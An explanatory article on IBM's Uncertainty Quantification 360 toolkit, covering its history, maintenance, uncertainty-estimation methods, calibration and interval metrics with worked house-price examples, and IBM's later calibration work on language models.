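# Uncertainty Quantification 360 (UQ360): IBM's toolkit for estimating and communicating the uncertainty of AI models

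## What UQ360 is, where it came from and what became of it

Uncertainty Quantification 360 (UQ360) is an open-source Python toolkit that IBM Research released in June 2021. Uncertainty quantification, or UQ, means estimating how far off a machine learning model's prediction may be, or how likely it is to be right. Developers can use UQ360 to produce these estimates, measure how reliable they are, correct them, and show them to the people who act on the predictions.

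Uncertainty estimates are needed because most models return an answer for any input. A model trained only on photographs of ten skin diseases will pick one of the ten when shown an eleventh, and may give that answer a high confidence score. *Uncertainty Quantification 360* (Ghosh, Liao and colleagues, 2021), the paper that accompanied the release, calls this a typical failure of state-of-the-art prediction models. When new data break the assumptions behind the training, the model can make a wrong prediction with high confidence instead of abstaining.

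In IBM's announcement, excerpted in Datanami's *IBM’s Uncertainty Quantification 360 Toolkit Boosts Trust in AI* (2021), the researchers Prasanna Sattigeri and Q. Vera Liao describe a nurse practitioner who diagnoses skin disease with the help of an AI system. If the system's confidence is high, the nurse accepts its diagnosis; otherwise the nurse discards it and refers the patient to a dermatologist. This works only if the reported confidence is accurate. If the system reports 95% confidence on cases it gets right only 60% of the time, the nurse will accept many wrong diagnoses, and the dermatologist will never see those patients. If the reported confidence is always too low, the nurse will refer everyone to the dermatologist and the system will save no work.

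### The basic concepts

Sattigeri and Liao also mention a house-price model. Suppose such a model predicts that a house will sell for $400,000. A prediction interval adds a lower and an upper bound, say $360,000 and $440,000, and the frequency with which the true price should fall inside such bounds, say 90%. You cannot check this with one sale, because a price of $455,000 may be among the 10% expected to fall outside. But if about 900 of 1,000 houses sell within their intervals, the intervals are well calibrated, which means that stated confidence matches observed frequency. If only 700 do, the model is overconfident, and a buyer who budgets by the upper bound will fall short far more often than expected. Calibration also applies to a classifier, a model that picks a category instead of a number. Of the diagnoses to which it gives 80% confidence, 80% should be correct.

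Some of an interval's width comes from chance, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Two identical flats in one building can sell for different sums because one seller was in a hurry, and a thousand more sales records of the same kind won't let a model predict whether the next seller will be. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge and shrinks with enough training samples. A model trained only on city flats has little basis for pricing a farmhouse, and records of farmhouse sales would help. VentureBeat's *IBM releases toolkit to help developers measure AI model uncertainty* made the same distinction in its launch coverage.

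If the developer starts recording a new kind of data, such as the state of each kitchen, it may explain price differences that looked random. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that high uncertainty in the data may point towards a better representation of the data, while high uncertainty in the model may call for more data. They trace uncertainty to every step of building a model, from collecting, cleaning and labelling the data to the simplifying assumptions in the learning algorithm.

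### The release of June 2021

IBM announced UQ360 at its Digital Developer Conference on 8 June 2021, as SiliconANGLE's *IBM is teaching AI models to express how confident they are* (2021) reported that day. Seven IBM researchers wrote the paper and are listed as equal contributors: Sattigeri, Liao, Soumya Ghosh, Jiri Navratil, Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy, Yunfeng Zhang and Kush R. Varshney.

They wanted to make it common practice for AI developers to quantify, evaluate, improve and communicate uncertainty, and to encourage research on how UQ connects with other parts of trustworthy AI, such as fairness and transparency. Sattigeri's *Trustworthy AI* slides, on the US National Academies website, give an example of the connection with fairness. A system can hand its least certain cases to a human expert and decide the rest itself. As it hands over more cases, its accuracy on the rest may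 rise on average but fall for an under-represented group.

The release consisted of the Python package, written guidance, an interactive web demonstration and a set of notebooks. The package contained more than ten UQ algorithms, along with metrics for judging their output, all with a common interface. It was compatible with scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, so developers could add it to existing code. The notebooks combined explanation with runnable code and worked through applications in fields such as healthcare and finance. The demonstration introduced UQ through a house-price application.

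The guidance covered how to choose a method and, drawing on psychology, how to show the result. It matters more than a manual usually does. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the right method depends on the underlying model, the data, the user's goal and whether the task is to predict a number or a category, and that a poorly chosen method can mislead. Users can't easily notice this, because a badly calibrated interval looks the same on the screen as a good one.

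An intrinsic method is a model built to produce uncertainty estimates along with its predictions. An extrinsic method adds uncertainty estimates to a model that lacks them, or improves the estimates a model already produces.

Sattigeri and Liao called UQ360 "the first comprehensive toolkit of its kind". ADTmag's *New Trusted AI Dev Tool from IBM* (2021) reported a more modest claim, that it was one of the first toolkits to combine a comprehensive set of UQ algorithms with the means to measure and improve their output. The modest claim is easier to defend, since several of the methods in the package were decades old and the novelty lay largely in putting them together.

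### IBM's other toolkits

UQ360 is one of a series of toolkits. In the National Academies slides, Sattigeri asks what it takes, besides 99% accuracy, to trust an AI system's decision. Four further questions follow, which are whether the decision is fair, whether it is easy to understand, whether anyone tampered with it, and whether the system knows its limitations.

By 2021 IBM already had a toolkit for each of the first three. AI Fairness 360, from 2018, helps developers find and reduce bias in datasets and models. AI Explainability 360, from 2019, collects algorithms that explain a model's output. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, from 2018, helps developers test and defend models against attacks, such as slipping corrupted examples into the training data. UQ360 addresses one part of the question about limitations, the chance that a given prediction is wrong. Even a well-calibrated confidence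 score won't reveal that the developers trained the model to predict the wrong thing.

The June 2021 announcement names one more predecessor, AI FactSheets 360, which is for documenting AI models and existed by September 2020. Sattigeri's slides list seven toolkits, adding AI Privacy 360 and Causal Inference 360. The slides have footers from 2021 and 2022 but cite a conference abstract from April 2023, so the current list probably dates from about two years after UQ360. AI Privacy 360 and Causal Inference 360 may be missing from the announcement because they came later, or only because IBM left them out.

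Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic, writing for IBM, reported that a committee of LF AI, the Linux Foundation's organisation for open-source AI, voted on 18 June 2020 to host three of the toolkits: AI Fairness 360, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and AI Explainability 360. LF AI's *AI Fairness 360* page dates that toolkit's transfer to July 2020, and LF AI & Data's *3 Trusted AI Toolkits Join LF AI as Newest Incubation Projects* (2020) announced all three in September. The toolkits gained new websites, new locations on the code-hosting service GitHub, and open governance that no single vendor controls.

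UQ360 was not among the donated projects. It appeared almost nine months after the foundation's announcement, and in May 2026 its code was still under IBM's GitHub account. Its one visible tie to the donated projects is that IBM's *UQ360* README directs would-be contributors to two channels in the AI Fairness 360 community's Slack workspace. UQ360's upkeep has depended on IBM, and it is impossible to know whether the project would have been more active under a neutral host.

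### Maintenance and reuse

IBM promoted the toolkit for a while after the launch. *Uncertainty Quantification 360* (2022), a hands-on tutorial at the data science conference CODS-COMAD, covered the demonstration and then use cases with different algorithms and metrics.

IBM's *UQ360* has three versions, 0.1, 0.1.1 and 0.2, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public store from which Python users install software. Safety CLI's *Uq360* page, part of a database of software vulnerabilities, dates version 0.1.1 to 4 October 2021. The date of 0.2 is uncertain. Safety CLI still listed 0.1.1 as the latest version in December 2024, which would suggest a late release. But according to the upload record, whoever uploaded 0.2 used Python 3.7.10 and version 3.4.2 of the upload tool twine, both of which came out in 2021, so it seems likelier that 0.2 was uploaded early and Safety CLI missed it.

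A new user in 2026 faces several obstacles. The README lists Python 3.7 as the only supported version on macOS, Ubuntu and Windows, and the Python project ended support for 3.7 in June 2023. The PyPI package is labelled for Python 3 in general, so it may well install on a newer version, but IBM does not guarantee that it will run. The README's command for copying the source code points to IBM's internal GitHub server, which outsiders cannot use. They can instead copy the code from the public GitHub page or install the package from PyPI, though with PyPI they may have to download the example notebooks separately.

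Small problems have also gone unfixed for a long time. In January 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *IBM/UQ360 issues and pull requests* list showed a report of broken links to one method's demonstrations and a README fix from the same user, both still open after five months. An automated request to update an outdated dependency had been open for more than a year. The README still describes the library as "in development". Such delays are not unusual for research software whose authors have moved on to other work, but a team that wants to put UQ360 into a product should expect to maintain it alone.

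IBM's documentation page, *Welcome to uq360's documentation!*, was online in July 2026. The README recommends the interactive demonstration as a gentle introduction, but it is unclear whether the demonstration still works.

Other developers have worked around the maintenance problem by copying UQ360's code into their own projects. For example, the documentation of CliMB, an AI assistant that clinicians use to build predictive models, shows a full copy of UQ360 among its third-party packages, including the extrinsic methods, the Bayesian neural networks and the metrics. Developers who hold such a copy can adapt it to newer versions of Python without waiting for IBM's next release, but they would have to carry over any later corrections from IBM by hand.

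UQ360 also still appears in the literature. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) reviews tools for assessing trustworthy AI. It lists two tools each for fairness, robustness and explainability, but only UQ360 for uncertainty. This is evidence of UQ360's reputation more than of its use, since the paper describes the toolkit largely in terms of its stated goals and doesn't report running it.

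### IBM's later work on language models

Two of the seven authors, Ghosh and Sattigeri, later studied the calibration of large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. With colleagues at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, they published a method called Thermometer (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024). *Thermometer* starts from evidence that language models are often well calibrated after their initial training and lose some of that calibration when developers tune them to follow instructions. Many of the usual remedies need too much computation at this scale, because they require training several copies of the model or running it many times on each question.

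One cheap remedy is temperature scaling. A language model gives a score *z* to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a single positive number τ, the temperature, before the formula applies:

*p*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / τ)

If two candidate answers have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 88% at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model as it is, and 73% at a temperature of 2. The order of the answers never changes, so the model gives the same answer and only its confidence changes. To find the right temperature, a developer normally needs questions with known answers from the task at hand, but people constantly give language models new tasks for which no such set exists.

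Shen and colleagues therefore train a small second network, ψ, to predict the temperature from the questions alone. For each prompt *x* the language model already computes an internal representation φ(*x*). The small network turns each representation into a temperature, and the average over all *N* prompts in the task serves as the temperature for the whole task:

τ = (1/*N*) Σₙ ψ(φ(*x*ₙ))

Training uses several tasks with known answers. It adjusts ψ to make the correct answers as probable as possible under the averaged temperatures, while slightly favouring temperatures near 1. After training, the method needs only the prompts from a new task.

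The correction slows the language model by about 0.5%. Shen and colleagues also found that a Thermometer trained on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat improved the calibration of the 70-billion-parameter version. They present the method as a step towards universal calibration and claim success for new tasks that resemble the training tasks. The design is also limited because it uses one temperature per task, which lowers or raises confidence on every question and cannot single out those on which the model is most overconfident. In their comparison, however, the shared temperature worked better than a separate one for each question. In UQ360's terms, Thermometer is an extrinsic method because it corrects the probabilities afterwards without changing the language model.

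IBM then applied the idea to Granite, its own family of language models. Around October 2024, according to the file history of IBM Granite's *granite-uncertainty-3.0-8b-lora*, it uploaded an 8.5-megabyte adapter to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that gives a model a new ability without retraining the whole model. According to IBM Research's *Granite 3.0 8B Instruct* model card, the developers trained this one to imitate the output of a Thermometer calibrator. The model first answers a question as usual. A special marker then prompts it for a certainty score, which takes one of ten values from 5% to 95%. About three quarters of the answers that receive a score of 75% should be correct.

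IBM Research tested the adapter on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects that it had kept out of the training. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. Across subjects, this error averaged 0.20 for the original model and 0.064 with the adapter, and in the worst subject it fell from 0.60 to 0.10. The adapter's average error is smaller than the ten-point step between one possible score and the next. These results come from exam questions, however, and IBM warns in the card that individual scores may be surprising on questions designed to trip the model up. It also restricts the scores to the model's own answers and advises against real deployments. It suggests that the scores could be used to pass low-certainty requests to a larger model.

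IBM Research released a successor, the *Granite 3.2 8B Instruct* uncertainty adapter, and *A Library of LLM Intrinsics* (2025) packaged certainty scoring with other adapters for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. An "intrinsic" in that paper is a capability that software can call through a fixed interface, and is unrelated to UQ360's intrinsic methods. In 2026 certainty scoring became part of a regular product line. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* lists it in the Granite Core Library, which is available for all Granite 4.1 models.

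There is no sign that any of this work was added to UQ360. Shen and colleagues published their code in a separate repository, and IBM distributes the adapters with its Granite models. Neither appears in the UQ360 README.

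## Estimating uncertainty: adding a prediction interval to an existing model

Many developers who want uncertainty estimates already have a working model and would rather keep it than build a new one. The first example in IBM's README covers this case. It starts with a model that predicts a single number and adds a lower and an upper bound without changing the model.

The base model in the example is scikit-learn's gradient boosting regressor. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees' combined output is a single number, such as a house price, with no estimate of how far off it may be. UQ360 produces that estimate with a meta-model, a second model that learns to predict the base model's errors.

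### The worked example

The code splits the data into a training set, a calibration set and a test set, and fits the base model on the training set. It then passes the base model to UQ360's MetamodelRegression class, which fits the meta-model on the calibration set. For each test example, the class returns the base model's prediction and the two bounds.

With scikit-learn's default settings, the artificial dataset has 100 examples, of which 56 are used to train the base model, 19 to train the meta-model and 25 for testing. The data contain no random noise, so every error comes from what the base model failed to learn. Nineteen examples are enough to show that the code runs, but far too few for a meta-model to learn where a real model makes errors.

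Ghosh and colleagues credit the regression method to Navrátil, Arnold and Elder (2020), in *Uncertainty Prediction for Deep Sequential Regression Using Meta Models*. Call the input *x*, the true value *y* and the base model's prediction *ŷ*. In the simplest version, the meta-model *G* learns to predict the absolute error |*ŷ* − *y*| from the input and the prediction:

*ẑ* = *G*(*x*, *ŷ*)

The interval then runs from *ŷ* − *ẑ* to *ŷ* + *ẑ*. The following invented numbers show what the meta-model would learn from four house sales in a calibration set.

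| Sale | Base model's prediction | Sale price | Error to learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City flat A | $300,000 | $310,000 | $10,000 |
| City flat B | $420,000 | $406,000 | $14,000 |
| Farmhouse A | $350,000 | $430,000 | $80,000 |
| Farmhouse B | $500,000 | $440,000 | $60,000 |

A meta-model could learn from these sales to predict an error of about $12,000 for flats and $70,000 for farmhouses. If the base model values another flat and another farmhouse at $400,000 each, the flat gets an interval of $388,000 to $412,000 and the farmhouse gets one of $330,000 to $470,000.

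The table also shows why the meta-model needs data that wasn't used to train the base model. A gradient boosting model with enough trees can reproduce its training prices almost exactly. If these four sales had been in the training set, the errors might all have been around $2,000. The meta-model would then have learned that farmhouses are as easy to price as flats, and its intervals for new farmhouses would have been far too narrow. In the 2021 version of the example, by Ghosh and colleagues, a single call fits both models, so the user doesn't see the two sets of data being kept separate. The README's version makes this separation explicit, and it also suits a developer who has already trained the base model.

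These intervals are not yet set to contain a chosen share of the true values. A meta-model fitted in this way predicts the average size of the error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a band extending that far on either side of the prediction contains only about 58% of the true values, and a 90% band would have to be about twice as wide. Navrátil and colleagues find the right scaling factor using further held-out data, which is a form of recalibration. The README's example omits this step, so its bounds can't be assumed to be 90% or 95% limits.

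Errors can also be lopsided. For example, farmhouses might often sell for far more than predicted but rarely for far less. For such cases, Navrátil and colleagues give the meta-model two outputs. One estimates how far the true value falls below the prediction (zero if it lies above), and the other estimates how far it rises above. The interval can then extend further above the prediction than below it.

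They tested the method on hourly traffic in Minnesota and on simulated oil production, and report that it outperformed competing methods, even when the test data had drifted from the training data. But their base models were recurrent neural networks, which process sequences step by step, and in two of their three settings the meta-model either had access to the base model's internals or was trained together with it. These results are therefore only indirect evidence for the README's setup, which combines gradient-boosted trees, tabular data and a meta-model without such access.

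A meta-model also learns only the kinds of error that occur in its calibration data, so if that data contains no castles, its interval for a castle is unreliable. UQ360's *Algorithms* page lists a separate group of anomaly scores, which developers could use to catch such inputs before anyone relies on the interval.

### Meta-models for classification

A classifier's prediction is right or wrong, so there is no error size to learn. The meta-model learns the probability that the base model is right. Let *ŷ* now be the list of probabilities that the base model assigns to the possible classes. The confidence score is

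*z* = *G*(*ŷ*)

and *G* trains on examples labelled 1 where the base model's top choice was correct and 0 where it was not. The usual alternative is the softmax response, which simply takes the largest probability in *ŷ* as the confidence. A meta-model can use the whole list. It might learn, for instance, that a top probability of 60% is less trustworthy when a single rival class has the other 40% than when ten classes share it.

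This is a black-box meta-model, because it uses only the base model's outputs. A white-box meta-model also uses what happens inside. Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, compared the two, and UQ360's classification meta-models go back to this work. They attached a probe to each layer of a neural network, meaning a simple linear classifier that tries to name the correct class from that layer's values alone. The outputs of all the probes then served as the meta-model's input:

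*z* = *G*(*ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ₙ)

The test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained the base model on 30,000 images and the meta-model on another 10,000, kept 10,000 for tuning and tested on 10,000 more. Holding back 20,000 training images from the base model reduced its accuracy to 90.4%, compared with 92.5% for the same design trained on all 50,000.

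In a second round they replaced the labels of a random 30% of the training images with wrong ones, to imitate data from careless annotators. The base model's accuracy fell to 77.4%. They measured each confidence score by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. They also repeated the test after mixing in photographs from outside the ten classes, which the base model is bound to misclassify.

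| Confidence score | Clean labels | Noisy labels | Clean labels, unknown classes mixed in | Noisy labels, unknown classes mixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax response | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Black-box meta-model (gradient boosting) | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| White-box meta-model (logistic regression) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| White-box meta-model (gradient boosting) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

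The meta-models do no better than the softmax response when the labels are clean, but they help considerably when the labels are noisy, even though some of the meta-model's own training labels were also wrong. More than half of the improvement depends on access to the base model's layers. The label noise was random, whereas human annotators tend to confuse similar things, such as cats and dogs. The experiment does not show how well the scores would work with such mistakes.

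AUC also measures only whether the scores are in the right order. Scores can rank answers perfectly and still be too high, such as 95% where it should be 60%. When Chen and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the base model's probabilities, the AUC stayed essentially the same.

The meta-model classes in UQ360's documentation, Blackbox Metamodel Classification and Blackbox Metamodel Regression, are black-box, so a user should not expect the 0.88 in the table from them. The copy of the package in CliMB contains a white-box tool for gradient boosting, which computes features such as how deep in its trees a prediction ended up. But the tool is among the utilities, and a developer would have to connect it to a meta-model without help from the documentation.

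In UQ360, Ghosh and colleagues also include meta-models that predict a classifier's accuracy on a whole batch of new, unlabelled data. A bank that knows how accurate its classifier was last year could use one to estimate the classifier's accuracy on this month's customers, whose outcomes aren't known yet.

Research on meta-models continued after UQ360. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning Using a Dirichlet Meta-Model* proposes a Bayesian meta-model for classifiers that are already trained, on the grounds that retraining them for better uncertainty estimates takes a lot of computation and is often impossible.

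### Models with built-in uncertainty

A developer who is still choosing a model can instead use an intrinsic method, which needs no second model. UQ360's *Intrinsic UQ Algorithms* page documents several for regression. They differ in their assumptions about the data and the kind of uncertainty they capture.

| Method | Main assumption | Uncertainty captured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantile regression | No particular shape for the errors | Aleatoric |
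| Gaussian process | Similar inputs have similar outputs, and the noise is equally strong everywhere | Both, with separate epistemic bounds |
| Heteroscedastic network | Bell-curve noise whose strength depends on the input | Aleatoric |
| Ensemble of heteroscedastic networks | As above, and disagreement between networks reflects missing knowledge | Both, in one interval |
| Bayesian neural network | A prior belief about the size of the network's weights | Both, with separate epistemic bounds |

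Quantile regression fits one gradient boosting model for the lower bound and another for the upper. If the upper bound should exceed 95% of the true prices, training penalises each dollar a price lies above the bound 19 times as heavily as each dollar it lies below. The average penalty is lowest when the bound is at the 95th percentile. With a lower bound at the 5th percentile, this gives a 90% interval. The method doesn't measure uncertainty due to a lack of relevant training data, so the interval for a kind of house unlike those in the training data can be narrow and wrong.

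A Gaussian process bases its predictions on the smooth curves that pass close to the known points. These curves differ more where there are fewer known points nearby, so the epistemic bounds are wider there. UQ360's version assumes the same noise level for all inputs, so given enough examples of both flats and farmhouses, it would estimate the same uncertainty for both.

A heteroscedastic network drops that assumption. It has two outputs, a prediction *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, and Lightning UQ Box's *Theory Guide*, which explains the methods of a newer library, gives the quantity that such a network minimises:

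½ ln(2π*σ*²) + (*μ* − *y*)² / (2*σ*²)

A large *σ* reduces the penalty for a big error but increases the logarithmic term, so it lowers the loss only where errors are large. The network thus learns the noise level without the separate data that a meta-model needs for measuring errors. However, a network that has memorised its training set will underestimate the noise.

An ensemble trains several of these networks from different random starting points. With *N* networks and an average prediction *μ̄*, the total variance is

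(1/*N*) Σᵢ (*μ*ᵢ − *μ̄*)² + (1/*N*) Σᵢ *σ*ᵢ²

The spread of the predictions is the epistemic part and the average noise is the aleatoric part. Suppose three networks value a house at $380,000, $400,000 and $420,000, and each reports a standard deviation of $30,000. The epistemic part is about $16,000, the aleatoric part is $30,000, and the total is about $34,000. Data on more sales could reduce the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part. UQ360's ensemble class returns only the combined interval, so a user who wants to know whether more data would help has to compute the split separately.

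A Bayesian neural network replaces each weight, an adjustable number inside the network, with a probability distribution. Training starts from a prior distribution and updates it with the data. Exact updating is impractical, so UQ360 uses variational inference, which searches a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the exact answer. To make a prediction, UQ360 draws 100 sets of weights by default and compares their outputs. A Gaussian prior pulls all the weights moderately towards zero, while a horseshoe prior pulls most of them almost to zero but lets a few stay large. The horseshoe prior is useful when the developer suspects that much of the network is unnecessary.

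Another class in the documentation uses uncertainty estimates during training. It starts without a dataset and builds one by selecting which examples to generate. The method comes from research on materials that steer light, where each training example requires a slow physics simulation.

### The infinitesimal jackknife

The jackknife is an old statistical technique for measuring how much a model depends on its particular training data. You leave out one example, refit the model, note how the parameters change, and repeat for every example. If the parameters change a lot, the epistemic uncertainty is high. With 100,000 examples, however, you would have to train the model 100,000 times.

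The infinitesimal jackknife estimates these changes from a single trained model. It gives every training example *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, which is 1 in the original fit and 0 if the example is left out. For small changes in the weights, the new parameters are approximately

*θ*(*w*) ≈ *θ̂* − *H*⁻¹ Σᵢ (*w*ᵢ − 1) *g*ᵢ

Here *θ̂* is the vector of fitted parameters and *g*ᵢ is the gradient of example *i*'s loss. The example pulls the parameters in the direction opposite to *g*ᵢ. The Hessian, *H*, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss and measures how strongly the data as a whole constrain the parameters. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the parameters' path from the original fit as a straight line.

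For example, suppose a model's only parameter is the average price of ten flats, which is $400,000, and one of the flats sold for $500,000. Removing that flat lowers the true average to about $388,900. The formula gives a close estimate, $390,000, without recalculating the average.

The method works only on models whose loss can be differentiated twice, according to the documentation in CliMB's copy of the code. That rules out the README's decision trees, whose predictions jump from one value to another. The method is also hard to use on large networks, since the Hessian for a million parameters has a trillion entries.

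UQ360's sources classify the method inconsistently. Ghosh and colleagues describe it with the intrinsic methods, while UQ360's *Algorithms* page lists it as extrinsic, and the code derives it from the base class for methods that work on a trained model. Extrinsic is the better label, because a developer can apply the method to an existing model if the training data are still available. The documentation also lists the auxiliary interval predictor, which trains a second model to improve the calibration of the main one, as extrinsic, but CliMB's copy of the code classifies it as intrinsic.

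### How UQ360 compares with other libraries

IBM claimed that UQ360 was "the first comprehensive toolkit of its kind". The year after its release, *A Survey on Uncertainty Toolkits for Deep Learning* (Pintz, Sicking and colleagues, 2022) examined 180 GitHub repositories and found 11 that met its criteria for an uncertainty toolkit. UQ360 had the widest range of methods and was the only one to offer intrinsic methods, methods for existing models and recalibration. Nine of the others had only intrinsic methods, and Uncertainty Toolbox had only basic recalibration.

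The survey supports calling UQ360 "comprehensive", at least among toolkits for deep learning in 2022. Whether it was "first" depends on which toolkits count as the same kind. TensorFlow Probability and Pyro, which extend the deep learning frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch, are both older than UQ360, and Pintz and colleagues ranked all three as the most promising toolkits. The two older toolkits support a far wider choice of probability distributions, whereas UQ360's networks assume Gaussian noise.

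Pintz and colleagues also found UQ360 less flexible. Many of its neural network classes have a fixed training procedure, and some have a fixed architecture, so developers often have to edit the toolkit's code to change either. Inputs usually have to be tables, which makes sequences hard to handle. In exchange, the classes are simple to use and the code is easy to read. These limits matter less for the README's example, which uses tabular data and a base model from outside the toolkit.

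Newer libraries have concentrated on flexibility. Lehmann, Gottschling and colleagues (2025) built *Lightning UQ Box*, a PyTorch library, because existing implementations were "sparse and difficult to reuse". According to its *uq methods* page, developers pass in their own network and optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The library also handles images, including tasks that need an estimate for every pixel. Its *Theory Guide* calls it "the most comprehensive collection" of uncertainty methods for deep learning, and it does go well beyond UQ360 for neural networks. But its table of methods includes neither meta-models nor the infinitesimal jackknife.

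In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage et al. (2025) present another PyTorch library and benchmark its methods on classification, regression and image segmentation. More than four years after IBM's announcement, they still thought a unified tool was lacking. They had a reason to see a gap, since they were introducing their own library, but Lehmann and colleagues had independently made a similar complaint. TorchUncertainty's *Uncertainty quantification in PyTorch* page lists three conference papers that used the library, one of them on image generation.

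Other projects are broader or more specialised. LMU Munich's *probly* works with scikit-learn and several deep learning frameworks, and also covers large language models. *TorchCP* (Huang et al., 2025) concentrates on conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on held-out data to set intervals.

Lightning UQ Box or TorchUncertainty is now a better starting point for a new neural network, especially one that works on images. UQ360 is still useful when a team has a finished model for tabular data and some labelled examples left over. Even then, the meta-model method may stay useful longer than the package, because the team can build a basic one in a few lines of scikit-learn by computing the base model's errors on held-out data and fitting a second regressor to them.

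## Checking and correcting uncertainty estimates: comparing two sets of intervals

Nobody knows how often a meta-model's bounds contain the true values until someone compares the two. UQ360 has metrics for this comparison, and others for classifiers.

### Metrics for classifiers

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups a classifier's predictions into bins by confidence. If bin *j* holds *n*ⱼ of the *N* predictions, with average confidence *c*ⱼ and a share *a*ⱼ of correct answers, then

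ECE = Σⱼ (*n*ⱼ / *N*) |*a*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ|

Suppose a skin-disease system makes 100 diagnoses. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 95% and gets 48 right (80%), and gives the other 40 a confidence of 60% and gets 24 right (60%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

The result depends on the bins. CliMB's copy of UQ360 uses 10 by default and TorchMetrics' calibration error function uses 15, so the two can report different errors for the same model. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that ECE with fixed bins can also be substantially biased.

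ECE has a bigger weakness, which is that a useless model can score perfectly. If half of all patients have a disease, a classifier that gives every patient a 50% chance has an ECE of zero. The Brier score exposes it. In the multi-class form that bensemble, another Python library, uses, the score is

Brier = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σ_c (*p*ᵢ(*c*) − *o*ᵢ(*c*))²

where *p*ᵢ(*c*) is the probability that the model gives to class *c*, and *o*ᵢ(*c*) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lower is better. The 50% classifier scores 0.5. A classifier that is 90% confident every time and right nine times out of ten also has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is 0.18.

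UQ360 can also draw reliability diagrams and risk-rejection curves. A reliability diagram shows each bin's accuracy against its confidence, so an overconfident model's points lie below the diagonal. A risk-rejection curve shows how the error rate on the remaining cases changes as the system hands over more of its least certain ones.

### Coverage and width

For intervals, UQ360's *Regression Metrics* page defines coverage (PICP) as the share of true values that lie inside their intervals, and width (MPIW) as the average distance between the bounds *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ:

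PICP = (number of cases with *l*ᵢ ≤ *y*ᵢ ≤ *u*ᵢ) / *N*

MPIW = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*u*ᵢ − *l*ᵢ)

The ten invented sales below show why coverage is not enough. Both sets of intervals are centred on the same predictions and should contain 90% of the prices. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Sale | Error of the prediction | Set A | Inside A? | Set B | Inside B? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat 1 | 2 | ±20 | Yes | ±200 | Yes |
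| Flat 2 | 6 | ±20 | Yes | ±200 | Yes |
| Flat 3 | 10 | ±20 | Yes | ±200 | Yes |
| Flat 4 | 12 | ±20 | Yes | ±200 | Yes |
| Flat 5 | 16 | ±20 | Yes | ±200 | Yes |
| Flat 6 | 24 | ±20 | No | ±200 | Yes |
| Farmhouse 1 | 16 | ±80 | Yes | ±200 | Yes |
| Farmhouse 2 | 40 | ±80 | Yes | ±200 | Yes |
| Farmhouse 3 | 64 | ±80 | Yes | ±200 | Yes |
| Farmhouse 4 | 80 | ±80 | Yes | ±200 | Yes |

Set A covers 90% of the prices with an average width of $88,000. Set B covers all of them with a width of $400,000, but a range such as $200,000 to $600,000 is of little use to a buyer. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, point out that an interval that includes every possible number has perfect coverage. They therefore rank methods by the Winkler score, where lower is better. For 90% intervals, it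 is the average width plus 20 times the average distance by which values fall outside. In thousands of dollars, set A scores 96 and set B scores 400. UQ360's documentation does not list this score.

The second example in IBM's README makes this mistake. It tries quantile regression with eight different numbers of trees, from 1 to 50, aims for 95% intervals, and picks the version with the highest coverage, with "greater_is_better=True". A version that covers 99% therefore ranks above one that covers the intended 95%. With a single tree and the example's slow learning rate, quantile regression gives almost every input the same interval, so the search could well choose a model that has learned almost nothing from the inputs. Ghosh and colleagues print the same example in their paper. A developer who copies it would do better to reward closeness to 95% coverage and then prefer the narrower intervals.

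An average can also hide a group with poor coverage. UQ360 has a function that plots coverage across the range of one input. Plotting it against floor area, for example, would show whether the misses are concentrated among large houses.

### Comparing a model with its own constant band

Wider intervals tend to cover more of the true values, so a fair comparison holds either width or coverage fixed. In *Uncertainty Characteristics Curves*, Navrátil, Elder and colleagues (2021) compared a Gaussian process with quantile regression on artificial data with gaps in the training range. They scaled both sets of intervals until each missed 5% of the true values. They did the same with a constant band, which has the same width for every input, around each model's predictions.

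| Model | Average width of its intervals | Width of the constant band | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian process | 1.4 | 2.2 | 36% |
| Quantile regression | 2.6 | 1.7 | −53% |

The Gaussian process varies the width of its intervals appropriately, which makes them 36% narrower than a constant-width band. Quantile regression widens its intervals in the wrong places, so a constant-width band would be better.

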